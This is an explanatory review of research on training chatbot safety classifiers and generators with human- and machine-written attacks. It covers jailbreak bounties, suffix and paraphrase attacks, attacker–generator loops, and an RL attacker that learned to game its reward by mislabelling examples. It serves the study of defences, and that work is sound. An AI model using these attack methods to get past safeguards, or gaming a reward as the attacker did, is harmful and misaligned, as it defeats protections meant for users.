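They tried two ways of using a safety classifier. One was the two-stage system, with a change of subject as the safe reply. The other, which they call the baked-in method, used the classifier only before release. They ran it on the generator's training conversations, which included a large collection from Reddit, and wherever it flagged the last message or the target reply, they replaced that reply with a change of subject. They then trained the generator on a mixture of altered and unaltered examples, in proportions that controlled how often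 it learned to change the subject.

The table gives the share of replies that people rated acceptable. The semi-supervised classifier also trained on Reddit and other conversations that an earlier classifier had labelled.

| Safety classifier | Two-stage system | Baked-in generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Earlier classifier | 87.2% | 75.6% |
| Earlier classifier, semi-supervised version | 83.9% | 78.3% |
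| Classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 94.4% | Not reported |

In the two-stage system, the new classifier cut the remaining failures from 12.8% to 5.6%. That is 10 unacceptable replies instead of 23, so the improvement comes from 13 conversations. The new classifier did this while changing the subject less often in ordinary chats, in 0.3% of replies compared with 2.6% for the earlier classifier. People found the chatbot about as engaging as before.

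Xu and colleagues' test may have favored the new classifier. Its 180 conversations came from attacks on six systems, with 30 conversations per system, and these included the two-stage systems with the earlier classifier and its semi-supervised version. The classifier trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue did not exist yet, so no worker had searched for its weaknesses. This is a milder form of the effect that produced the zeros in 2019. If new workers had attacked the finished system, its score might have fallen below 94.4%.

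Some of the remaining failures are hard to spot from the wording. When a user asked, "If no one could see, would you kill another person?", the chatbot replied that this was a tough question and that it didn't know if it could do it. The new classifier did not flag this reply, which contains no hostile language and is disturbing only as an answer to that question.

### Why the baked-in result is only indirect evidence

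Baking in safety raised the share of acceptable replies from 55% to between 75% and 78% in two generators, a large gain without a classifier to screen their replies. But neither of the classifiers that relabelled the generators' training data had trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. They had trained on the 2019 attacks, among other data, and the examples they altered were existing training conversations rather than the chatbot's failures. The generators therefore benefited from human attacks only indirectly, through classifiers that other people had attacked. The experiment didn't test training a generator directly on its own failures.

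The same classifier also helped more when it screened replies than when it relabelled training data. One likely reason is that screening happens after the generator has replied, so it can catch unexpected mistakes. The baked-in generator has to recognise a dangerous conversation from its training examples, most of which came from Reddit rather than from people trying to trap a chatbot.

Results on easier conversations fit this explanation. The 2021 paper also tested the systems on 180 comments from Wikipedia discussions, where the offence is usually more obvious. The two-stage systems gave acceptable replies about 98% of the time, and the baked-in generator did best. It seems to have learned to handle open abuse very well but subtle provocation much less well.

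Xu and colleagues also trained a generator from scratch with changes of subject included in its training. An automatic check on Reddit conversations flagged only 0.1% of its replies, because it changed the subject 97% of the time. People rated 68.3% of its replies acceptable when it was under attack, a lower share than for either generator in the table. A developer who relied on the automatic check would have picked it over both of them.

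### Learning from the public

Paid workers may attack a chatbot differently from the people who use it. Meta put BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, on a public website in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analyzed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed about a quarter of these as adversarial because the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each.

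Failures were much rarer than in the earlier studies. Independent raters judged 0.59% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones. Users could mark replies as inappropriate, but their reports were unreliable. The raters considered 46% of the 2,272 marked replies good. Xu and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to label about 23,000 messages, usually with three people labeling each one.

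Adding labelled deployment data to the classifier's training raised its F1 on such data from 51.4 to 98.4. The old score is artificially low because the old classifier had screened replies during the deployment, so any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. The new score is surprisingly high for a judgement on which people often disagree, and may be partly due to how closely the test messages resembled the training messages.

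Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of training item on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of the generator. They used ordinary training on replies it should imitate and a method called the Cringe loss on replies it should not produce. At each word of a bad reply, the Cringe loss picks another word to which the generator gives a high probability and trains the generator to make that word more likely than the bad one. The table gives the share of replies that the updated safety classifier labelled safe, and the share that a separate model, trained to predict people's ratings, labelled good. The last four rows each add a change to the good-and-bad training in the second row.

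| Training | Safe, harmless conversations | Safe, most adversarial conversations | Good replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 98.2% | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Imitate good replies, suppress bad ones | 97.8% | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| Also suppress unsafe replies | 98.0% | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| Replace unsafe replies with one fixed change of subject | 100% | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| Vary the change of subject to fit the conversation | 100% | 99.4% | 87.7% |
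| Vary it, and suppress it in harmless conversations | 100% | 99.6% | 90.4% |

Training the generator on replies with general "good" or "bad" labels improved quality but not safety. Xu and colleagues suggest that the labels covered too many other faults, such as going off topic, and that some of the "good" replies may have been unsafe. Suppressing the unsafe replies hardly helped either and often made the generator incoherent, perhaps because it had too few good replies to learn from.

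Safety improved sharply once the generator had safe replies to imitate in place of its unsafe ones. When the replacement was always the same line, the generator changed the subject far too often, so Xu and colleagues varied the wording to mention the topic at hand. Besides the failures, which taught the generator when to change the subject, they used harmless conversations as counterexamples, in which changing the subject was the reply to suppress.

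The updated classifier that produced these safety scores had also picked out the unsafe replies for training. A score of 99.6% therefore means that the generator had learned to avoid what this classifier flags, and harms the classifier misses would not lower the score. Human ratings would be more convincing, but for the full-size model Xu and colleagues collected them on 213 conversations that had been harmless up to that point. They used both the quality model and the updated safety classifier to label this model's replies as good or bad, and repeated the training three times. Good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4% and inappropriate ones fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

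Public users also marked fewer of the new model's replies as inappropriate, 0.07% compared with 0.15%. That comparison covers 957 conversations, so each percentage probably represents fewer than 20 replies. Because both models ran behind the updated safety classifier, the difference comes from the generator. These ratings suggest that the generator improved in everyday use, but they don't confirm the near-perfect safety scores under attack.

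### Test failures from the same source as the training failures

In each study, the failures used for testing came from the same collection effort as the failures used for training. The same instructions, the same pool of attackers and the same target systems shaped both. Later classifiers also took the earlier tests, which makes it possible to see how far each improvement spread. These are their F1 scores:

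| Failure cases in the training data | 2019 attacks on a classifier | 2020 attacks on chatbots | Public deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 85.9 | 60.7 | – |
| 2019 and 2020 | 83.9 | 80.8 | – |
| 2019 and 2020 (BlenderBot 3's classifier) | 86.2 | 80.5 | 51.4 |
| 2019, 2020 and public deployment | 78.7 | 80.5 | 98.4 |

Each new batch of failures raised the score on its own test but not on the other two. Training on the public's conversations lowered the classifier's score on the 2019 attacks by 7.5 points, although those attacks were still in its training data. Xu and colleagues describe its performance on the older tests as similar, which is true of all of them except this one. The classifiers also differ in other ways, and the score of 51.4 is low partly by design, but the pattern gives little reason to expect that fixing one collection of failures will protect a chatbot against other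 kinds of attack.

People wrote all the attacks in these studies and checked most of the labels. In the 2019 and 2020 studies, the attackers changed tactics when a classifier blocked them, whereas the reinforcement-learning attacker that Perez and colleagues built kept asking about invisibility. Three people verified the labels in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, while a machine-generated failure usually gets its label from a single automatic judge. An automated attacker can supply many more failures than these workers did, but the failures may be more repetitive and their labels less reliable, so they may not produce the same gains as human attacks.

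## Do machine-generated failures make safety classifiers better?

Retraining on human-written attacks improved Facebook's classifiers, mostly against more attacks of the same kind. A machine-written failure can have the same effect if it is correctly labeled and the classifier gets it wrong. The formula for training a classifier shows why both conditions matter.

Let p be the classifier's probability that a message is unsafe, and let y be the label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The usual loss is

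−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The classifier computes a raw score and converts it into p, the probability that a message is unsafe. Each training step pushes that score in proportion to y − p, where y is 1 for an unsafe message and 0 for a safe one. For an unsafe message, y − p is 0.01 if the classifier already gives it a p of 0.99, and 0.95 if the classifier missed it with a p of 0.05. The missed message therefore pushes the score 95 times as hard, so a few real failures can change a classifier more than many easy examples.

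The judge's errors move the score as much as its correct labels do. If a harmless message has a p of 0.05 and the judge labels it "unsafe", the label pushes the score by 0.95 in the wrong direction.

A classifier can learn the wrong pattern even from correctly labeled examples. If all the new unsafe examples mention chemicals, the classifier can reduce its loss most easily by flagging any mention of chemicals. Developers therefore often pair a harmful example with a harmless one that is otherwise similar. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is unsafe after "Should I hurt myself?" and safe after "Should I apply for the job?", so a classifier trained on both can't rely on the wording of the reply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) apply the same idea to whole topics in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Their rules on chemical weapons list permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry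 and common medications, alongside forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They consider the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal.

### An early test on story endings

One of the first careful tests was *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The researchers gave a generator three sentences of a fan-fiction story and asked for one more in which no one was injured. A 304-million-parameter classifier screened the suggestions, and they counted any injury it let through as a catastrophic failure.

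They attacked the classifier in three rounds, retraining it after each:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and a program discarded the paraphrases that the classifier already caught. This gave 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. This gave 4,904 examples.

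People labelled everything. They judged only 21% of the paraphrases to be injurious, compared with 46% of the passages from the first round. The human labels were needed because assuming that every paraphrase was a successful attack would have mislabelled about four in five of them.

Ziegler and colleagues kept the training set at 166,210 examples by removing an ordinary story passage for each attack they added. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, they needed 20 minutes for the original and 44 for the final one, although the last figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 31 to 67 minutes).

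The classifier's performance on ordinary stories stayed the same after retraining. On about 100,000 new passages, 2,447 of them injurious, every version missed two or three injuries and blocked roughly a quarter of the harmless passages. The original version missed only two, so this test could detect damage from retraining but could show almost no improvement. Human raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. Blocking a quarter of harmless passages is tolerable for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but would make a chatbot very annoying to use.

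Doubling the time is a real gain, but it depends on who is attacking. The contractors' successes against the final classifier were often borderline, such as a passage that only implied that a character's father had died. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries. Attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so they were mostly failures that retraining had missed rather than created.

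It is harder to tell how much the machine-generated examples helped. The time to find a failure rose with each version of the classifier, including the one trained on paraphrases, but people had written the originals and checked the results. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to write attacks by itself and did not succeed. The team had tried fully automatic attacks in 2021 and stronger ones in 2022, and a former member later wrote that these didn't seem to improve adversarial training significantly. Some of the attacks produced strings of almost random words that the classifier wrongly passed and to which a small generator assigned high probability. Correcting those errors does little to improve the classifier on real stories.

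### Searching for types of attack the classifier hasn't seen

Changing examples in a way that can't affect their labels avoids the problem with the paraphrases. Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2023), in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, added random words to the ends of labelled messages, including conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. An insult followed by random words is still an insult, so the old label still applies. They report that the resulting classifier could reduce the success rate of attacks by up to 60%. The added noise imitates one known kind of attack, in which a meaningless string follows the request.

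A program that could find unfamiliar kinds of failure would be more useful. *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues at Google, 2024) measured how often current methods do this. The researchers used online comments with five types of toxicity: insults, threats, obscenity, sexually explicit remarks and attacks on a person's identity. For each type, they gave an attack method 25 toxic comments that did not contain it. The method had to turn these into comments that belonged to the missing type and got past Perspective, a public toxicity classifier. The table gives the range over the five types.

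| Method | Fooled the classifier | Belonged to the missing type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 6–20% | 10–34% | 0–2% |
| Rewrite with a small language model | 35–49% | 5–14% | 0–5.4% |
| Have a large model choose a new type, then rewrite | 22–32% | 14–26% | 1.2–5.0% |

The method that fooled the classifier most often usually produced the same kinds of toxicity it started from. At best, about one attack in twenty was both successful and new. Perez and colleagues found the same trade-off between difficulty and diversity when attacking a chatbot.

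Even that figure is uncertain. Lal and colleagues calculated the rates from samples of 50 comments, so 5% means two or three comments. A language model sorted the comments by type, and its labels matched human labels only 76% to 86% of the time. Its errors may explain why swapping in synonyms seemed to produce the missing type so often. Researchers had already named and labelled all five types, so they were new only to the attacker. Finding a harm nobody has thought of is presumably harder. Lal and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on the attacks, but they gave them to the team behind Perspective for that purpose.

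### A reinforcement-learning attacker that learned to mislabel

By 2025, language models were good enough to write millions of training examples for classifiers. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) tried this at Apple in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, using a classifier with only 300 million parameters that reads the user's message but not the reply. They began with augmentation, which means adding paraphrases and machine-written variations of existing messages without checking whether the classifier misclassifies them.

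On ToxicChat, a benchmark of real messages to a chatbot, adding 100,000 generated examples to the training data raised the classifier's F1 score from 49.2 to 58.9, but adding a million raised it only to 55.4. Keeping only the examples that most resembled real ToxicChat messages raised it to 77. Filtering therefore helped more than adding data alone did, but it requires a sample of real messages from the setting where the classifier will be used.

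For the adversarial part, Ilin and colleagues started again from a cleaned mixture of public datasets. They fine-tuned an attacker model on messages that were hard for the classifier, used it to generate 10,000 new messages, and trained the classifier on those. They then replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, rewarding the attacker with the classifier's loss on each example. The table gives results on ToxicChat. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarizes precision over all possible thresholds, whereas F1 depends on one threshold.

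| Training data for the classifier | F1 | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public datasets | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Plus examples from the fine-tuned attacker | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| Plus examples from the reinforcement-learning attacker | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| The same after a second round of reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 69.4 |

The fine-tuned attacker's examples made the classifier better at ranking messages by risk, which raised its AUPR, but lowered its F1 at the existing threshold. Resetting the threshold might recover some of the lost F1. After the second round of reinforcement learning, both scores were lower than with no attacker, so the threshold can't fully explain the decline.

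Ilin and colleagues found another problem when they read the attacker's output. The attacker was rewarded for raising the classifier's loss, which is just as high when the label is wrong as when the classifier is wrong. Mislabeled examples were easier to produce, so the attacker learned to write unsafe text when it was supposed to write safe text, and the reverse. The classifier then trained on the wrong labels. A separate judge that checked each label before the attacker was rewarded would have removed much of the incentive to produce mislabeled examples.

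Results on other benchmarks were better, and the fine-tuned attacker's examples raised F1 by 2 to 3.5 points on three of them. The largest gain was on HarmBench, which here contained only unsafe messages, so a classifier could get a perfect score by flagging everything. The paper concludes that synthetic data and adversarial training together let a small classifier match much larger ones. Its scores support this claim much better for the data and the cleaning than for the reinforcement-learning attacker.

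### Coverage or difficulty?

Ilin and colleagues' filter worked by choosing relevant examples rather than hard ones. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, October 2026) examines this distinction more directly. Checkervarty trained activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal states while it processes a conversation. Because the language model has already done most of the processing, a probe takes very little computation to run and can learn from a few dozen examples.

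Checkervarty trained probes to detect three concepts: situations where a mistake would be serious, replies that could harm a person, and replies that do what the user asked. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The tests covered four to six kinds of conversation for each concept, such as doctor–patient dialogues or advice about a moral dilemma. For each kind, Checkervarty compared three training sets: only examples of that kind, the full mixture, and the mixture without that kind. The table gives the median number of examples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement, and how much of the improvement remained when the training set left out that kind.

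| What the probe detects | Examples needed, same kind only | Examples needed, full mixture | Gain that remains without that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 11 | 117 | 67% |

Each kind of failure was about equally easy to learn alone. The concepts differed in how well training on one kind helped a probe detect another. A probe trained on harmful advice in one setting detected most harmful advice in other settings, but a probe trained on unjustified refusals was of little use for detecting replies that contradict a source document.

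Checkervarty also offers a rule for predicting this before deployment. Train a probe on one kind of generated conversation, test it on the others, and call the result T. Here T is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With K kinds in all, the full mixture should need about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and R is 1. If they have nothing in common, T is 0.5 and R is K, so each kind needs its own examples. For harmful replies, with four kinds and a T of 0.86, the rule gives 1.8, and the measured value was 2.1. For instruction following it gives 3.0 and the measured value was 6.3, so the rule is better at putting concepts in order than at setting an exact budget.

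"Difficulty" in the title refers to how many examples each kind needs, not to how often an attack succeeds. A separate experiment comes closer to testing failure cases as training data. Language models wrote conversations to fool a probe, and a judge model labelled them. When the judge confidently disagreed with the probe, the conversation was added to the training set, along with a lightly edited copy that had the opposite label. This ran for ten rounds. Some of the attacking models were given only the concept, while others were also given a description of the kinds of conversation in the test. Scores are the same probability as T. They are averaged over four attackers, except in the last column, which gives the score for the best single set of about 590 ordinary generated examples.

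| What the probe detects | Before the attacks | After, concept only | After, with description | Best ordinary set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| Harmful reply | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.907 |
| Reply that follows the instruction | 0.742 | 0.785 | 0.867 | 0.932 |

None of the 24 attack runs finished with a higher score than the best set of ordinary examples for its concept. Attacks helped most in instruction following, where about 250 adversarial examples did as well as 170 to 350 ordinary examples written from the same description. For two of the concepts, telling the attacker what kinds of conversation to cover helped more than the attacks themselves.

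Neither made much difference for harmful replies, the concept closest to what a safety classifier detects. Most of the remaining errors came from one test set. A language model audited that set's labels and rejected about a sixth of them, so some of the probe's apparent failures may be mistakes in the labels.

These results are a good reason to write down the expected kinds of conversation before paying for an attacker, but they are weaker evidence against adversarial data in general. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and the attack experiment used internal states from a single model. A probe can use only information that this model already computes, so hard examples might improve it less than they would improve a classifier whose parameters can all change. The description that helped so much also came from someone who knew how the tests were built, whereas a developer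 writing one before release has to guess which kinds of conversation to expect.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested machine-written training data on the largest scale, in classifiers that protect its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues start from a constitution, a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted topics. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies on each topic, and a program then varies them by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them. The model also writes new attacks from descriptions of known ones. These attacks are not necessarily failure cases, since the method doesn't require them to have fooled an earlier classifier. Harmless messages from contractors help reduce over-refusal.

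In the main test, 405 people could win up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. The classifiers were an early version that also refused many harmless requests. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained answers to all ten test questions, even with half the detail an unprotected model would give. The protection was strong but not complete, since Anthropic's later post *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty.

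A second version was practical enough for everyday use, raising the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. With these classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of machine-written attacks that were absent from the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Because the comparison is with having no classifier, it doesn't show how much the attacks in the training data contributed. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues could separate the effect of attacks in the training data from the effect of having a classifier because they had trained a control classifier on ordinary offensive messages. The equivalent control here would be a classifier trained on the same constitution without the automated attacks.

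In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the older pair of classifiers with a single one trained on synthetic data made in the same way. It was the same kind of classifier that had previously checked only users' messages, and it had no special training for its new task. So its lower rate of serious weaknesses came from something other than collecting more failures.

Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find. Attackers found four in the older system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each, and one in the new system, after 100 hours. One case is too few to establish a trend.

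Running a larger classifier on all traffic took about 50% more compute than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight classifier that screens everything and passes on only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the total. Attackers made 569,000 queries against this system and found 5 serious weaknesses, almost the same rate as before. None was a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found some universal jailbreaks with automated tools and a lot of effort.

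The final version uses an activation probe for the first check, which takes little computing, and combines a probe with an ordinary classifier for the second. It used less than a fortieth of the computing that the single large classifier needed, and it flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a way to get fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. The questions and the rewards changed between some of these tests, so small differences between the systems mean little. But the first generation's drawbacks clearly weren't necessary for the protection it gave.

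### Rapid response

Experts can still break such systems, so a developer also needs a way to repair a classifier after an attack appears, when there may be only one or two examples to learn from. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues used a language model to generate many similar attacks from each observed one, then used these to update the defence. Ziegler and colleagues had done something similar with GPT-3 paraphrases, but they started from hundreds of human-written attacks.

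Peng and colleagues tested five methods, and the best one fine-tuned a classifier of users' messages on the multiplied attacks. Given one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kinds, but only by a factor of more than 15 on variants that differed from the training examples. A success rate of 30%, for example, would fall to about 0.1% and 2% respectively. Those variants were still related to strategies that someone had already observed. If a strategy were entirely new, the developer would have no example to multiply until someone reported one.

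## Do machine-generated failures make the generator safer?

A better safety classifier stops more harmful replies from reaching users, but the generator still produces them. In 2019, before language models could write convincing attacks, He and Glass built an automatic loop that trained a generator not to produce such replies.

### Searching for malicious replies and suppressing them

He and Glass started from 500 malicious sentences that people had written, such as "i will kill you". For each one, a program searched for an input that would make a chatbot give that sentence a high probability. The inputs could be innocent. After "ok give me a minute to see what you have in the first place", one chatbot gave a high probability to "no one will help you".

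The program counted a hit if the chatbot gave the malicious sentence at least as much probability per word as it typically gave real replies in ordinary conversations. A hit is therefore a reply that the chatbot could plausibly write, but did not necessarily write, when picking words at random according to their probabilities. Chatbots that always picked the most probable word hardly ever produced these sentences.

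The loss that He and Glass wanted to minimize has two terms:

L(θ) = E[ c(x, y) ] + λ E[ −log P(y* | x*) ]

In the first term, x is an input, y is the generator's reply, and c is 1 if the reply is bad and 0 otherwise. The average of c is the generator's failure rate. In the second term, x* and y* are a message and its real reply from the ordinary training data, so this term is the usual loss for learning to converse. The weight λ sets how strongly training preserves ordinary conversational ability. He and Glass used 0.1 for one chatbot and 1 for two others.

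The gradient of the first term is the average of c(x, y) ∇ log P(y | x). Moving against this gradient makes each bad reply less probable, which is the suppression step from the first section. In practice, the program applied this step to the pairs its search had found, regardless of how often the generator would have written those replies on its own, so it corrected rare failures as strongly as common ones.

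After each pass through the list, the program searched again for inputs that worked against the updated chatbot. To test whether the repair extended to other malicious sentences, He and Glass searched for inputs that would produce 500 they had not used in training. They also tried adding machine-written paraphrases to the training list. The table gives the hit rate on these 500 held-out sentences for chatbots trained on technical-support chats (Ubuntu), telephone conversations (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles).

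| Chatbot | Before | 500 training sentences | With 500 paraphrases | With 2,000 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 12.6% | 2% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Switchboard | 27.6% | 13.4% | 5% | 2.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 36.6% | 12.2% | 7% | 6% |

Without paraphrases, the Switchboard chatbot's hit rate fell to 3.8% on the sentences it had trained on but only to 13.4% on the others, so much of the repair was specific to the exact wording. The paraphrases closed most of that gap, even though the model that wrote them sometimes changed the meaning, for example by turning "i will kill you" into "i 'll kill myself".

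The new sentences were very similar to the old ones. For example, the training list contained "you are stupid" and the test list contained "you are so stupid". The results therefore show that suppression can spread to other wordings of an insult, but not that it spreads to a different kind of harm. The test also used the same search that had supplied the training inputs, and another method might have found inputs that this search missed.

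The repaired chatbots mostly kept their ability to hold ordinary conversations. He and Glass measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real replies. Perplexity rose from 59.5 to 62.1 for the most heavily repaired Ubuntu chatbot. For the OpenSubtitles chatbot, it started at 70.8 and ranged from 68.8 to 77.9 after repair, without a clear trend. The exception was the damage to common words described earlier, which was worst when λ was small. He and Glass reduced this damage by exempting those words from the penalty.

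### Suppression, imitation and preference

Most later studies also gave the generator a good reply to learn from, either alone or paired with the bad one. The gradient of the DPO loss shows how a pair combines the other two signals. If m is the difference between the two log-ratios in the earlier formula, one training step is

θ ← θ + α β σ(−βm) [ ∇ log P(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log P(y⁻ | x) ]

The first gradient makes the chosen reply more likely, and the second makes the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−βm) is one half when training begins and shrinks as the generator learns to favour the chosen reply, so pairs it has already learned have little further effect. He and Glass needed a separate test to decide when to stop suppressing a reply.

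| Training signal | What the generator learns | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the bad reply | Which reply to avoid | Another bad reply gains the lost probability, or useful words become improbable |
| Imitate a good reply | Which reply to give | The bad reply stays probable, or the generator uses the good one where it doesn't fit |
| Learn from a preference pair | Which of two replies to favour | Both replies become less probable and the generator writes a third |

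Preference training can lower the loss while making the good reply less likely. This can happen, for example, if the good reply becomes half as probable and the bad reply becomes a hundredth as probable.

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) compared imitation and preference training on the same data. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to follow instructions, without any safety training, and attacked it with another model. When Llama 3 gave both a safe and an unsafe reply to the same attack, they used the two as a preference pair for preference training and only the safe reply for imitation. The table gives attack success rates on about 2,000 test attacks.

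| Training | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the safe replies | 62.2% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
| Learn from preference pairs | 62.2% | 21.4% | 11.0% |

Training on preference pairs worked far better than imitation, which made no progress in the first round. One possible reason is that Diao and colleagues mixed in ordinary conversation data to preserve general ability. A generator trained on ordinary data alone became slightly less safe, with a success rate of 65.1%. The roughly 2,000 safe replies may have been too few to offset this effect when the generator only imitated them. More passes through the data or a different mixture might have narrowed the gap.

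*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports two results that also favour going beyond imitation. The study used AI agents to look for better training methods. On jailbreaks, the agents started with imitation and switched to preference training once it scored better. A separate experiment tested sycophancy, where a chatbot gives in to a user's mistaken belief. The best method limited to plain imitation closed 6% of the gap to a perfect score. Methods that also trained the generator to match the full word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself closed up to 18.7%, and methods with no restrictions closed up to 26.4%. This experiment used one small model and one run per condition, so the ranking could differ elsewhere.

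### Imitating its own good answers

Imitation can work, however. At Meta, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MART*, made both an attacker and a generator from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, and gave the attacker about 1,700 human-written attacks to start from. Each of their four rounds had the same steps:

1. The attacker takes attacks that worked before and writes similar ones.
2. The generator answers them.
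3. Two reward models, trained to predict human preferences, score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
4. Attacks that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker. Answers that score well on both measures become replies for the generator to imitate.

The failures in this loop mainly train the attacker. When the generator gives one answer per attack, a successful attack leaves it no good answer to imitate, so it learns only from attacks it already handled well. Ge and colleagues partly addressed this in two rounds. In the first, they produced more good answers by putting a safety instruction before the attack. In the last, they sampled several answers to each attack, so an attack that produced a bad answer could also produce a good one.

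The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe.

| Test attacks | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, same source as the starting attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Human-written, from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Written by the attacker in that round | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

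Attacks in the fixed tests succeeded less often with each round, including those from another organization. But the attacker's new attacks worked slightly more often in the second round than in the first, and in the last round they still succeeded about twice as often as attacks from the first test set. By then, Ge and colleagues were running short of successful attacks for training, and they suggested adding human attackers or other automated methods.

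Human raters confirmed the improvement but found it smaller. On the first set of attacks, they judged 17.2% of answers unsafe before training and 8.0% after, a reduction of about half, compared with 85% when measured by the reward model. The same reward model had selected the training answers, so the generator may have learned to give answers that it scored as safe but people didn't accept. But the reward model also flagged fewer of ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers than people did, and neither of those models had trained on its scores. The reward model may instead miss the subtler failures of safer chatbots.

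Ge and colleagues found that selecting good answers mattered more than collecting many. When they varied the selection thresholds, the best setting kept 272 answers, and looser settings that kept more than 600 gave no improvement. Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% on their own test prompts between the first and fourth rounds, but barely changed on a public test.

The style of the attacks mattered too. Ge and colleagues replaced their attacker with an algorithm that adds strange, often ungrammatical text to a harmful request. These attacks were the most successful in the first round, but their success fell sharply once the generator had trained on them. That training also did little to protect the generator against ordinary human-written attacks. It could learn to spot the odd text without learning much about the requests themselves.

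Diao and colleagues reported that MART did much worse than their own method, but their scores for MART are identical to the imitation scores in the earlier table. The comparison is weak evidence about the original MART, which used a model eight times as large and selected answers for helpfulness as well as safety.

### Attacking the repaired generator again

Diao and colleagues tested whether an attacker that adapts to the repair will still succeed, which a fixed test can't show. They updated both the attacker and the generator in each of three rounds, then tested every version of one against every version of the other. In each round, the attacker wrote five attacks for each of 5,000 starting prompts, and the generator answered each attack five times. Llama Guard 2, a successor to Inan and colleagues' classifier, judged each round's 125,000 replies.

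On the fixed test, attack success fell from 62.2% to 7.0% over the three rounds. On two public sets of harmful prompts, it fell from 24.9% to 5.1% and from 20.4% to 2.5%. The attackers had these success rates:

| Attacker | Original generator | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
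| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The original attacker almost never succeeded against the final generator. But the final attacker succeeded 74% of the time, more often than the original attacker did against a generator with no safety training. It had not been trained on the final generator, since its last update used attacks on the previous version. When the attacker and generator had been updated the same number of times, the success rates were, in order, 55%, 59%, 51% and 74%, which gives no sign that the generator was getting better at resisting the updated attackers.

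The results were very different when a smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, served as both attacker and generator. When both had been updated the same number of times, the attacker's success rate fell from 32.9% to 25.9%, 6.1% and finally 1.1%. The Qwen generator may have learned a more general defence, but the Qwen attacker was also weaker, and even its final version succeeded only 57% of the time against the original generator. Testing the Qwen generator against the stronger Llama attacker would help separate these two explanations.

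The final Llama attacker also had some success against public chatbots, which helps to put the 74% in context:

| Chatbot | Fixed test | Final Llama attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SEAS generator after round 3 | 7.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's safety-trained version | 5.5% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4 | 15.5% | 66.0% |

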